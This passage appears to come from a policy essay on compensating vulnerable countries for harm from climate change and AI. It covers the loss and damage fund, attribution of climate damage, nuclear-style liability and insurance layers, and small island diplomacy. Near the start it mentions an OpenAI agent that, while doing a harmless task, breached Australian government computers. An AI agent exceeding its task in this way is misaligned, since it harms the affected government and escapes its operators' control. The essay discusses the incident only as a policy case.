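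Developers were already testing their models for hacking ability, so the United States would not be very convincing if it replied that it could not have foreseen the breach. The same defence will be much less convincing next time, because the Court held that due diligence can become more demanding as knowledge improves, and every developer country now knows that an agent with a harmless task can attack a foreign government's computers.

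The case for a duty to warn is stronger. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania had to warn the ships because it knew about the mines. The United States can argue that it can't pass on a warning it never received, but a government that doesn't require companies to report such incidents has chosen not to know about them. The response to the 1986 Chernobyl accident is a useful precedent. The Soviet Union admitted the accident after two days, when Swedish instruments had already detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to notify each other of nuclear accidents. A similar agreement for AI would need deadlines for companies to report to their own governments, and an official in each country responsible for receiving the warnings. If OpenAI's email had gone to such an official, the prime minister's office might not have waited nine days.

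Causation, the great problem in climate cases, would be easy to prove here because there was one agent, one company and one server, and OpenAI admitted what had happened. Australia could ask for an apology, for rules to prevent another breach, and perhaps for the cost of its investigation. In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 for damage to a wetland, including some of Costa Rica's expenses in responding to it. But Australia can't bring such a case without American consent, and it has little reason to sue its main ally over a test file.

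Australia is also far from the most vulnerable country an agent could have attacked. It has an intelligence agency that can check OpenAI's account and a prime minister who can complain to Altman directly. A small island state whose health ministry had the same weakness would probably have had to take OpenAI's word for what its agent did.

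## Loss and damage: compensation after the harm is done

To get compensation from a court, a vulnerable country has to find one that can hear the case, then prove that another state broke the law and that the breach caused its loss. A fund that paid whenever the harm occurred would require none of this. Vulnerable countries have asked for one since 1991 to cover loss and damage, which is climate harm that neither emissions cuts nor adaptation prevented. They now have a fund, but it is tiny, and rich countries' contributions are voluntary.

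### From an insurance pool to a voluntary fund

In December 1991, while governments were negotiating the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of AOSIS. The pool would have paid small island and low-lying developing countries for losses from sea level rise. Industrialised countries would have had to fill it, and a formula set each one's contribution:

*contribution = cost of the pool × ½ × (country's share of income + country's share of carbon dioxide emissions)*

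A country with 30% of the contributing countries' total income and 40% of their total emissions would pay 35% of the cost, or $350 million towards a pool of $1 billion.

Vanuatu's formula gave equal weight to ability to pay and contribution to the problem, a choice that later treaties avoided. But it counted recent emissions instead of cumulative ones, so Britain would have paid nothing extra for the coal it burned in the nineteenth century. Vanuatu adapted the formula from a 1963 treaty on nuclear accidents while the climate convention was being negotiated. That treaty divided costs half by income and half by the power of each country's reactors. The adaptation is a precedent for using one danger's liability rules to deal with another.

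Industrialised countries did not accept the pool. The convention asks governments to consider insurance, among other actions, but sets up no scheme. Progress after that was slow, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), a project that tracks climate finance. In 2013 governments created the Warsaw International Mechanism, whose committee gathers knowledge, coordinates organisations and encourages support, but has no money to give out. The Santiago Network, created later, arranges technical advice. It first helped a country, Vanuatu, in 2025.

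The 2015 Paris Agreement gave loss and damage its own article, Article 8. In exchange, the United States and other rich countries had the decision adopting the agreement state that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". They also kept loss and damage out of Article 9, which requires them to provide climate finance.

The paragraph has less legal effect than it seems to, because it limits what Article 8 means but doesn't cancel claims under customary law. Several island states, including Tuvalu and Vanuatu, put that understanding in writing when they joined the agreement. The paragraph's political effect was greater, because rich countries made it their condition for discussing money. Developing countries won a fund at the 2022 climate conference in Egypt, after a long campaign in which small island states were prominent. The 2023 decision in Dubai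 that opened the fund again ruled out liability and based the payments on "cooperation and facilitation".

### How the fund works

The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage has a board of 26 members. Developing countries, which receive the money, hold 14 of the seats, including two for small island states and two for the least developed countries. Their majority gives them less power than it might, because the board negotiates until its members agree and can't make anyone contribute.

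The World Bank hosts the fund's staff and looks after its money for the first four years. Developing countries opposed this arrangement because they feared the Bank would weaken the fund's ties to the climate treaties, while rich countries argued that it would get the fund running sooner and attract more money. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) describes how a dispute with the Bank over who may receive money directly held up a programme in July 2026 that was meant to help poor countries prepare for loss and damage. The Bank's agreement with the fund requires recipients to have safeguards equivalent to those of the big development banks, and the Bank was not satisfied with the board's way of checking this.

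Governments provide nearly all the money, although the fund can also take grants and cheap loans from private donors, according to Climate Funds Update's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. All contributions are voluntary, and no formula assigns countries a share. At the opening in Dubai, the United Arab Emirates pledged $100 million, the same as Germany, even though the climate treaties class it as a developing country. Its wealth comes from oil, so it would owe something on any of the three moral grounds.

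Developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change may apply to the loss and damage fund. The decisions that created it don't list which countries qualify, though rich countries had wanted to restrict it to a limited group. According to slides from the UNFCCC, the UN climate secretariat, the fund's trial phase has $250 million, and at least half of that is for small island states and the least developed countries. Countries can request grants of $5 million to $20 million. The money can go straight into a government's budget, which no other large climate fund offers. Because it comes as grants, it doesn't add to the debts these countries already have from earlier disasters.

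A government still has to write a proposal and wait for the board to approve it, so the fund resembles a development agency more than the insurance pool that Vanuatu asked for. Insurance can pay much faster. When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in 2025, a $150 million catastrophe bond paid out in full because the storm had crossed a threshold written into the contract. Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. With ordinary catastrophe insurance, the vulnerable country or its donors usually cover the cost of that interest. Vanuatu's pool would also have paid out quickly, but the countries that caused the danger would have paid the premiums.

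### The balance after Antalya

The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overall deal. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed pact, which lacked clear language on fossil fuels and on scaling up finance. It also reports limited results on help after disasters. In the table, the figures for money available and requested from the fund are from Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026), and the total for pledges is from Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine.

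| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged since 2023 | $822 million |
| Paid in and available, July 2026 | $474 million |
| Set aside for the first grants | $342 million |
| Set aside for Nepal, October 2026 | About $20 million |
| Requested by countries | $2.8 billion |
| Approved by the end of the conference | Nothing |
| Paid out to countries | Nothing |

The $474 million includes $27 million in promissory notes, written promises to pay on demand. The World Bank treats these as cash, but South Africa's board member warned against "spending what we actually don't have". Rich countries had yet to pay another $128 million promised in signed agreements, and had pledged a further $197 million without signing anything.

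The board received 176 requests, averaging $15.9 million each. At that size, the $342 million would pay for about 21 of them. In July it had four requests ready, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, but decided to consider a larger package in December instead. After its July decisions it had less than $100 million left to commit to anything else.

Estimates of need are far larger. Climate Funds Update cites a study that puts economic and other losses in developing countries at $447–894 billion a year by 2030. CVF-V20's *$250 Million Approved for Initial Phase of Loss and Damage Fund*, from a group of vulnerable countries, gives $395 billion for 2025. At $400 billion a year, the $474 million would cover about ten hours of losses. These estimates are rough model results, and nobody expects one fund to cover every loss.

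Nepal was the first country to ask the loss and damage fund for emergency help. The Bhote Koshi floods of 26 August 2026 caused at least $2.69 billion in losses, and the government needs at least $4.71 billion to rebuild, according to *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a statement by Fill The Fund, which campaigns for a larger fund. Fifty-seven days after the floods, the fund's board held its first emergency meeting and set aside about $20 million, less than 0.5% of the rebuilding cost. Nepal still had to submit a proposal for the board's approval. Rich countries insisted that the decision should not set a precedent.

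In Antalya, developing countries asked governments to instruct the fund to set up a way to pay quickly after disasters. China wanted a deadline, so that the next disaster wouldn't need another special meeting. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the EU called this micromanagement and that the negotiators running the talks removed the request. The final text also dropped a line about the importance of adequate and predictable resources, though that line would not have obliged anyone to pay.

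The fund's director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, told Pacific leaders in Antalya that the fund had to move "from being ridiculous to being relevant", according to PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026).

The United States left the fund in March 2025. The Star's *United States quits board of UN climate damage fund, letter shows* (2025) reports that the US board member resigned with immediate effect, and a Treasury spokesperson told Newsday that the country had withdrawn from the fund entirely. The United States had pledged $17.5 million, about 2% of the total, and The Star reported that it was unclear whether it would still pay. Losing the largest historical emitter matters more than losing the money, because other governments now have to explain to their own voters why they should pay for damage that the United States did more than any other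 country to cause.

### Putting a price on one emitter's share

A compulsory fund would need some way to work out what each emitter owes. In *National attribution of historical climate damages* (2022), the climate researchers Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated how much income each country's emissions had cost every other country. Their method goes roughly like this:

1. Run a simple climate model with the whole world's emissions, then run it again without one country's emissions. The difference in global temperature is that country's contribution.
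2. Use the results of more detailed climate models to turn this difference into a change in temperature for each country.
3. Apply the relationship between temperature and economic growth in past data to estimate what the change did to each country's income.
4. Add up the gains and losses over the years.

"National Attribution of Historical Climate Damages" estimates that US emissions caused $1.91 trillion in losses between 1990 and 2014, and Chinese emissions $1.83 trillion. The five largest emitters together caused about $6 trillion, equal to 11% of the world's output in one year. Mexico lost almost $80 billion because of US emissions, while Canada, which is colder, gained almost $250 billion. The United States pledged $17.5 million to the loss and damage fund, about one dollar for every $109,000 of losses its emissions caused.

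In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Callahan and Mankin applied a similar method to companies. This time they counted only the economic losses from extreme heat, measured by the five hottest days of each year. They estimated that emissions from 111 fossil fuel producers and their products cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Chevron's share was probably between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion.

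The top of Chevron's range is more than four times the bottom. Each step adds uncertainty, and the economic step probably adds the most, because economists disagree about whether a hot year slows growth permanently or only reduces output for a while. Such estimates can also depend heavily on a few numbers. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a widely cited forecast of climate losses, by a different team, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted it.

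Both papers also leave out much of the harm that vulnerable countries care about, including land lost to the sea. The loss of an entire island could therefore add little to anyone's bill. These omissions make the totals more likely to be too low than too high, but they don't make any single company's figure more precise.

Attribution also doesn't settle who should pay for a given tonne. The same tonne of carbon dioxide may be attributed to Chevron, which sold the petrol, to the United States, where somebody burned it, or to the driver. The totals for countries and companies overlap, so adding them would count much of the damage twice. A law New York passed in 2024 would charge large fossil fuel producers $75 billion over 25 years, in proportion to their past emissions. The money would go towards protecting New York, and none of it would reach Vanuatu. The companies' allies and the federal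 government have challenged the law in court.

An AI accident will often be easier to trace to its source, but finding someone who can afford to pay could be harder.

### Paying for an AI accident

Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to manage its network. The agent misinterprets an instruction and blacks out three countries for two days, costing hospitals, factories and shops $12 billion. Losses on this scale are realistic even without AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover no more than a fifth.

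*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares how governments have paid for harm from vaccines, nuclear accidents, financial crises and pollution, and considers which features of those schemes could be used for AI. Tran doesn't propose a particular scheme, but the features could fit together fairly well for harm that leaves survivors to compensate.

#### Strict liability and a single payer

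Under strict liability, a hospital in Zambia would have to show only that the system caused its loss, and the developer would pay whether or not it had been careless.

Tran raises the objection that strict liability is unfair, or pointless, if nobody could have predicted what the system would do. It may be unfair to the developer, but excusing the developer leaves the loss with the hospital, which had even less chance of predicting it. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to investigate dangers they would otherwise prefer not to know about.

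Compensation works badly for slow and scattered harm. Tran's examples are biased systems and the gradual erosion of reliable information, where the damage may have no clear date and no single system may have caused it. Climate change has the same problem, which is one reason pollution treaties have dealt with sudden spills much better than with gradual damage. A workable AI scheme would probably have to start with sudden events, such as blackouts and cyberattacks.

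The nuclear treaties combine strict liability with a rule called channelling, which sends every claim to the reactor's operator. If a manufacturer's faulty valve causes a meltdown, victims claim from the operator, not the manufacturer. The operator also pays if terrorists caused the accident. Victims then know whom to claim from, and courts in the country where the accident happened hear all the cases. Germany and Austria objected when governments drafted the first of these treaties, because the rule can let a careless supplier escape liability.

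Nuclear power has an obvious single payer, whoever owns and runs the reactor. Tran describes a less clear case, in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, making the local company liable for all the claims could bankrupt it before the patients got much money. Making Meta liable instead would force it to pay for a product it didn't build and may never have heard of. Tran thinks finding the right payer may be practically impossible.

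That seems too pessimistic for some cases. A frontier developer that runs an agent on its own computers, as OpenAI did in the Medicare breach, can watch the agent, stop it and buy insurance, much like a reactor operator. In the blackout, the claims should go to the developer if it ran the agent as a service for the power company. If the power company had downloaded and altered the model, the developer could not have intervened, and the power company would be the better choice.

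#### Layers of insurance

No private insurer would promise to cover an unlimited loss, and in the 1950s this kept American companies from building nuclear reactors. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Under it, operators bought as much private insurance as they could get, which was about $60 million at the time, and the government promised to cover up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with payments from the industry.

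Today, each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to pay up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. With about 95 reactors, this can raise nearly $16 billion. The owners pay in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor, so the full amount would take around seven years to arrive. If the damage exceeds the insurance and these payments combined, operators owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do.

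The table shows what a version for AI might look like, with invented amounts for the blackout.

| Layer | US nuclear accident | AI blackout costing $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | Developer's own policy pays $1 billion |
| Payments from the industry after an accident | Nearly $16 billion | Ten developers pay $500 million each, or $5 billion |
| Public or common money | Congress decides | International fund pays the $4 billion it has saved |
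| Left unpaid | Anything Congress refuses to cover | $2 billion |

The industry layer gives companies a reason to care about each other's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. AI developers that might each owe $500 million for a competitor's mistake would have a similar reason to share information about dangerous failures.

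The layers would be less reliable for AI, though. Reactor accidents usually happen one at a time, but thousands of companies may rely on the same model, and a single fault could affect them all at once. Insurers are wary of losses like this because they can't use the premiums of unaffected customers to pay the affected ones. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would have to promise much more to reach the same total.

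Even in a rich country, nuclear insurance can fall far short of the damage. Japanese law required the owner of the Fukushima plant to arrange cover of ¥120 billion, about $1.5 billion at the time. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, more than eighty times as much. The owner had unlimited liability but could not have paid without enormous government support.

After a nuclear accident in western Europe, the Paris Convention and its supplementary treaty provide at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's government and €300 million from the member countries together. The last layer derives from the 1963 treaty from which Vanuatu took its formula. Tran points out that poor countries might be unable to meet such minimums. If an AI treaty required Kenya to guarantee €500 million before its citizens could claim, it would exclude the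 people who most need it. The developer country should provide the guarantee instead.

Another weakness is that a treaty doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the main nuclear liability treaties when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing. An AI scheme without the United States or China could fail in the same way, and Tran expects their rivalry to make an agreement difficult.

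#### Payment without a defendant

Sometimes there is nobody to sue. If criminals use a downloaded model to shut down a hospital and investigators never find them, strict liability doesn't help the victims. A no-fault scheme could still pay them, because eligibility depends on whether they suffered a particular kind of harm, not on who was responsible.

COVAX, the international programme that supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had a scheme like this. Anyone seriously injured by a vaccine could apply for a fixed payment without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. Tran notes that the scheme covered people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts, where suing a foreign drug company would have been hopeless. It also protected the manufacturers, since anyone who accepted the money gave up the right to sue.

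For AI, the trigger for compensation could be an event an inspector can verify, such as a hospital losing its computers for more than 24 hours in an attack that used an AI system. But the use of AI is harder to establish than whether a patient had a vaccine, which a doctor can usually confirm, because attackers don't announce which tools they used. A fund that paid for every cyberattack would soon run out of money. It may be simpler to cover a list of essential services against all large cyberattacks and accept that AI companies will pay for a few attacks that didn't involve AI.

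Small payments would also be a problem. The vaccine scheme based its payments partly on average income in the victim's country, so it paid less for a death in Malawi than for one in a richer country. This makes the scheme's costs easier to predict, but victims of someone else's AI system might reasonably find such a formula insulting.

### Who keeps the profits?

Tran mainly worries that borrowing these schemes could let AI companies keep the profits while the public pays for the losses. Governments had a good reason to pay for vaccine injuries, because vaccines also protect people who don't take them. It is less clear that a company's chatbot or trading agent benefits everyone in this way. If companies know the public will pay, they may take more risks, and governments might compete to offer them the weakest rules. According to Tran, few scholars want the state to cover the whole cost of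 AI harm unless it was closely involved in creating the risk.

The natural reply is to make the developers pay into the fund. The United States has done this for ordinary childhood vaccines since 1988. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents has funded more than $5 billion in compensation for injuries. International funds for oil spills work similarly. The shipowner pays first, without proof of fault, up to a limit. If the damage exceeds that limit, a fund pays the rest up to a second limit, using compulsory contributions from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea.

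Generative AI companies earn nearly $200 billion a year, according to an estimate that You and Bye quote. A 1% levy would raise about $2 billion a year. In five months it would raise more than governments have pledged to the loss and damage fund since 2023, and in two years it would cover the $4 billion that the international fund pays in the blackout example.

A levy answers the objection only if it covers most of the risk, because any limit on what developers pay leaves the remaining losses to victims or taxpayers. In 2008 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Price-Anderson limit on nuclear liability was worth about $600,000 per reactor per year to operators, a small sum because very large accidents are unlikely. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI, so a limit for AI developers might be a small subsidy or an enormous one. Governments should therefore set it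 high and review it often.

A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same rate, which gives neither a reason to change. Car insurers charge bad drivers more, and an AI fund could similarly raise the rate for developers that perform badly in safety tests or report incidents late. OpenAI would then have paid a higher rate for its delay in reporting the Medicare breach.

Some developers give their models away and have little revenue to tax. If someone uses one of those models in an attack, other companies will pay to compensate the victims. This is unfair to those companies, but motorists in many countries already accept a similar arrangement, in which insured drivers pay for a fund that compensates people who would otherwise get nothing after being hit by an uninsured driver.

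The remaining difficulty is how to make an American or Chinese company pay, since a small island state can't tax OpenAI's worldwide income. The oil treaties are a partial model. A large tanker can't enter a member country's ports without a certificate of insurance, even if it is registered in a country that never joined the treaty. Countries could similarly bar a developer from selling AI services to their hospitals, banks and power companies unless its insurance covered victims abroad. India or the European Union could do this without Washington's approval. Tuvalu would have to join with larger markets, because a developer would lose little revenue by leaving it. The rule wouldn't stop people from downloading free models, but it would apply to the companies with most of the money.

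### What giving up liability bought

Developing countries accepted the wording against liability in 2015 and again in 2023. If they hoped that rich countries would give more once they had less reason to fear lawsuits, they were mostly disappointed. The United States got the wording it wanted, pledged $17.5 million and then left. The other contributors have stayed, but they refused to hold a pledging event in 2026 and resisted even the word "urging" in a request for new money.

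Without the wording, there might be no fund at all. A small fund may also grow, and governments may find it harder to neglect once it starts paying. Vanuatu's compulsory pool never paid anyone. But by November 2026, after a long wait of thirty-five years, the fund had not paid anyone either.

The nuclear, oil and vaccine schemes don't require companies to admit guilt, and a vaccine manufacturer may have done nothing wrong. The schemes have money because the law compels companies to pay. An AI fund could probably also work without an admission of blame, which developer countries would resist, as long as contributions were compulsory.

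Nuclear companies accepted compulsory payments because the Price-Anderson Act limited their liability in return, and many of them would not have built reactors at the time without that limit. AI developers would also like limited liability, and governments could offer it to those that carry insurance and pay a levy. President Milei has offered developers limited liability in Argentina without first asking them to pay for it.

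Governments would have to make this bargain before a serious accident. In 1957 no company knew whose reactor would fail, so they all had a reason to share the cost. By 1991 it was clear which countries had emitted most of the carbon dioxide, and those countries had a strong reason to refuse a pool that would make them pay. AI developers don't yet know which of them will cause the first disaster, so each could still see a shared scheme as protection.

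## How small island states gained influence, and whether AI has an equivalent

Governments seldom accept compulsory payments or strict limits unless someone keeps demanding them. In the climate talks, some of the most persistent demands have come from countries like Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people and almost no economic power. The small island states had nothing to threaten anyone with, yet they got their temperature goal into a treaty and their legal question before the UN's highest court. They have had much less success getting other countries to burn less fossil fuel.

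### An alliance without an office

In November 1989, fourteen small states met in Malé, Maldives, to discuss rising seas. A year later, island governments founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) at a world climate conference in Geneva. Negotiations on the UN climate convention had not yet begun, so the alliance could take part from the first session. It now has 39 members. *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025) points out that the alliance has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter.

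Acting as a bloc helps small island states keep up with climate talks. A conference holds many meetings at once, and a country that sends four people can't follow them all, so AOSIS members divide up the subjects, and one delegate can speak for all 39. The alliance's chair, Ilana Seid of Palau, says that individual islands "have little leverage" but together "can speak pretty loudly" (Delgado and Fraser, 2026, *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'*). The talks also work by consensus, so a bloc of 39 can hold up a decision. But Saudi Arabia can do that on its own, so the consensus rule alone doesn't explain the islands' influence.

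Political scientists describe much of the rest of the islands' influence as borrowed power. Lawyers from a small organisation in London drafted texts for the alliance and joined its delegations in negotiations. Evidence came from the UN's climate science panel, which published its first report in the year AOSIS was founded. The islands' moral standing came from emitting almost nothing while facing the worst of the damage, and they were good at drawing attention to this. In October 2009, for example, the Maldivian cabinet met on the sea floor in diving gear. *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (Águeda Corneloup and Mol, 2014) examines how states that other governments usually marginalise exercised this kind of moral leadership before the Copenhagen conference.

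The table compares some of the alliance's main demands with the results.

| Year | What AOSIS wanted | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | A compulsory insurance pool for sea level rise | To consider insurance |
| 1994 | Rich countries to cut carbon dioxide 20% below 1990 levels by 2005 | Kyoto Protocol: about 5% by 2008–2012 |
| 2009 | A binding treaty to keep warming below 1.5°C | Copenhagen Accord: non-binding, 2°C, with 1.5°C to be considered later |
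| 2015 | A limit of 1.5°C | Paris Agreement: "well below" 2°C, and efforts towards 1.5°C |

Until 1997, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had far more influence on the climate talks than the size of its members would suggest. The UN climate convention recognises small islands as a special case, and they have a reserved seat on the bodies that run the process. After 1997, progress became harder. Betzold, Castro and Weiler compared three periods between 1995 and 2011 and found that AOSIS had become less active relative to others. Its members also agreed less about forests than about cutting emissions, though they remained a close-knit group. In the later talks, AOSIS had a lasting effect on the agenda but didn't get the deep, binding emissions cuts it asked for.

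### How 1.5°C got into the Paris Agreement

The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of the Copenhagen Accord among themselves and chose a warming limit of 2°C, but the islands did get a promise that governments would consider 1.5°C by 2015. That promise proved useful because it led to an official review in which more than seventy experts answered governments' questions over two years. The review's final report rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe, so the islands could quote a UN document instead of arguing from their own fear of drowning.

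Small island states also needed allies. During 2015 Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, invited ministers from rich and poor countries to a series of private meetings. The group went public as the High Ambition Coalition in the second week of the Paris conference. It included the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and the United States and Brazil joined within days. The coalition crossed the usual division between rich and poor countries, which made it awkward for the large emitters outside it to say that they spoke for the developing world.

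Among the rich members, the United States and the EU joined because they wanted China and India to accept commitments, and an alliance with sympathetic small islands helped to isolate those two countries. The islands also made a concession by accepting the wording against liability.

Without pressure from vulnerable countries, the Paris Agreement would very likely have stopped at 2°C. The EU had backed that limit since 1996, and no large emitter was campaigning for a stricter one. AOSIS can't take all the credit for the 1.5°C goal, because many of the least developed countries also wanted it.

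The 1.5°C goal then had some effect outside the talks. The Paris conference asked the UN's science panel for a report on it, and the report, published in 2018, found that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to meet the goal, about twenty years earlier than for 2°C. The British government asked its advisers what this meant for Britain, and in June 2019 parliament changed the country's legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut to net zero. The islands' demand therefore helped lead to a change in a rich country's law. It had much less to do with the falling price of solar panels, which came mainly from German subsidies and Chinese factories.

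### From a classroom to the Court

The campaign for the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion began in 2019 with 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu. Their environmental law course had prompted them to look for a legal route to climate justice, and they decided that an advisory opinion was the best one. They founded Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and wrote to Pacific leaders asking them to request an opinion.

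Vanuatu's government took up the idea in 2021 and assembled a group of eighteen countries to draft the question. The group included Germany and New Zealand as well as Bangladesh and Sierra Leone. The question was about every state's duties and contained no accusations, which made it easier to support. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted the request without a vote, with more than 130 countries as co-sponsors.

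In 2011, Palau announced a plan similar to the students' but dropped it when the United States opposed it. The two attempts are only roughly comparable, because by 2023 governments had adopted the Paris Agreement and seen a decade of worse disasters. Still, no large country was seeking such an opinion, and one would probably not exist without the students and Vanuatu. An idea from a classroom can reach the Court because the General Assembly decides by majority.

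### The record in tonnes and degrees

The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is about 50% more than in 1990, when island governments founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). UNEP calls a substantial breach of 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable". Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges.

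UNEP's most optimistic scenario now has warming peaking at 1.7–1.8°C, with about an even chance of falling back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. That would require emissions to drop by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The latest national pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, when a common estimate for existing policies was about 3.6°C. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It is impossible to say how much of this is due to the islands, but it is unlikely to be a large part, because they changed the goal while other countries decided how fast to move towards it.

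AOSIS has refused to give up the 1.5C goal. Its *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), a response to an earlier UNEP report, insists that the limit is a commitment under the Paris Agreement and that the Court's opinion reinforces it. The islands won both, and now use the opinion to defend the limit. They also depend on other governments' respect for science, which is one reason AOSIS (2025) protested about an "attack on science" at the June 2025 talks.

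### Antalya and the split among developing countries

Delgado and Fraser report that the islands went to the November 2026 conference in Antalya with three main demands: that governments keep the 1.5°C goal, provide $500 million for climate resilience, and provide $200 million for early warning of disasters. UNEP estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt, so the $700 million would cover less than a day of that need.

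Several vulnerable countries helped to reject the proposed COP31 pact, which didn't mention fossil fuels. Fiji's chief negotiator, Sivendra Michael, defended the refusal in an article summarised in Solomon Times' *Pacific states were right to refuse a weak COP31 deal* (2026). Michael argues that each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, so a weak text would have become the most that anyone could hope for in 2027. Without that text, the 2023 promise to move away from fossil fuels remains the minimum. During the talks, Fiji declared a national disaster because a drought had dried up its wells.

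Michael's reasoning makes sense for a country that cares mostly about the long-term direction, but it is less attractive to one that needs money now, and not every island agreed with it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, describe two groups of AOSIS members lobbying the conference's leaders on the same night. One sided with the EU, in the name of the High Ambition Coalition, and threatened to reject any text without a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. The other joined large developing countries and Arab states in asking for a text containing only what everyone accepted. The account relies on unnamed sources and is hostile to the EU, but it is evidence against the idea that the islands always take the same position.

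Both camps claimed a majority. Michael writes that more than 130 parties wanted the fossil fuel wording, while Chatterjee and Kung count over 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the plan. The talks have fewer than 200 parties, so these claims can't both be right if they are about the same proposal. Chatterjee and Kung reach their total by adding up whole blocs, though countries within each bloc probably disagreed a lot.

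Small island states and large developing countries have long disagreed over emissions limits. At Copenhagen in 2009, Tuvalu proposed a new binding treaty, and China, India and Saudi Arabia objected so strongly that the chair suspended the session. In Glasgow in 2021, India and China had the promise to "phase out" coal power changed to "phase down" at the last minute, over protests from Fiji and the Marshall Islands. Both sides appeal to justice. For the islanders, justice means that others must stop emitting before the islands flood. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said in Paris that climate justice required leaving developing countries enough room to grow. By that standard, a coal plant that brings electricity to a poor Indian district is fair, even though Tuvalu would see it as a threat.

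On AI, most poorer countries have so far sounded more like India than like Tuvalu.

### The story a country tells about AI

Three researchers with ties to the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, foresaw this problem. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue against the common assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter for preventing an AI catastrophe. Part of their case is about diplomacy, and it goes roughly like this:

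1. Poorer countries have often shaped international rules, even when they had little power.
2. They have most influence when many of them adopt the same narrative, a shared story about what the problem is and who should solve it.
3. If they adopt the story that highly capable AI is essential to their development, they will probably favour weak rules on it.
4. Weak rules would make it easier for developers to build and release dangerous systems.

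The first example is India at the Paris climate conference. Many developing countries held that giving up fossil fuels would slow their growth, and India pressed that argument there. The Paris Agreement says developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts and only encourages developing countries to move towards them.

The second example is access to medicines. A 1994 trade agreement required countries to protect patents for at least twenty years, which kept HIV drugs expensive while the epidemic was killing people across southern Africa. South Africa and others argued that public health mattered more than patents. In 2001 African governments, joined by Brazil, India and others, asked for a special meeting. Later that year, trade ministers in Doha declared that governments could license cheaper copies without the patent owner's consent. A 2003 decision helped countries without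 drug factories import these copies.

The medicines case is better evidence of what argument can achieve. India was the world's third-largest emitter in 2015, so other governments needed its signature whatever it argued. South Africa had no comparable leverage over the drug companies' home countries, and its argument seems to have mattered more, though campaigners and the sight of people dying without treatment also helped.

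In both cases, though, poorer countries were asking for looser rules for themselves. Neither case shows that they can persuade powerful countries to accept tighter rules, as vulnerable countries would need to do for frontier AI. AOSIS tried to do this on climate, with much less encouraging results. The precedents therefore support Abungu and colleagues' worry more strongly than their hope. Poorer countries could probably help weaken an AI treaty, but it is doubtful that they could make the United States or China accept a strict one.

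Abungu and colleagues want officials to hear about the dangers before the development story becomes settled, for example at training conferences, though they don't say that the story is false. They also want rich countries to include poorer ones in negotiations from the start, because governments that have to fight for a place will distrust whatever is being negotiated.

### What poorer countries have said since

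The changing names of the international AI summits reflect a change in subject. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023. France hosted the AI Action Summit in 2025 and moved the focus away from catastrophe. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series held in a developing country, and built it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered skills, economic development and wider access to computing power.

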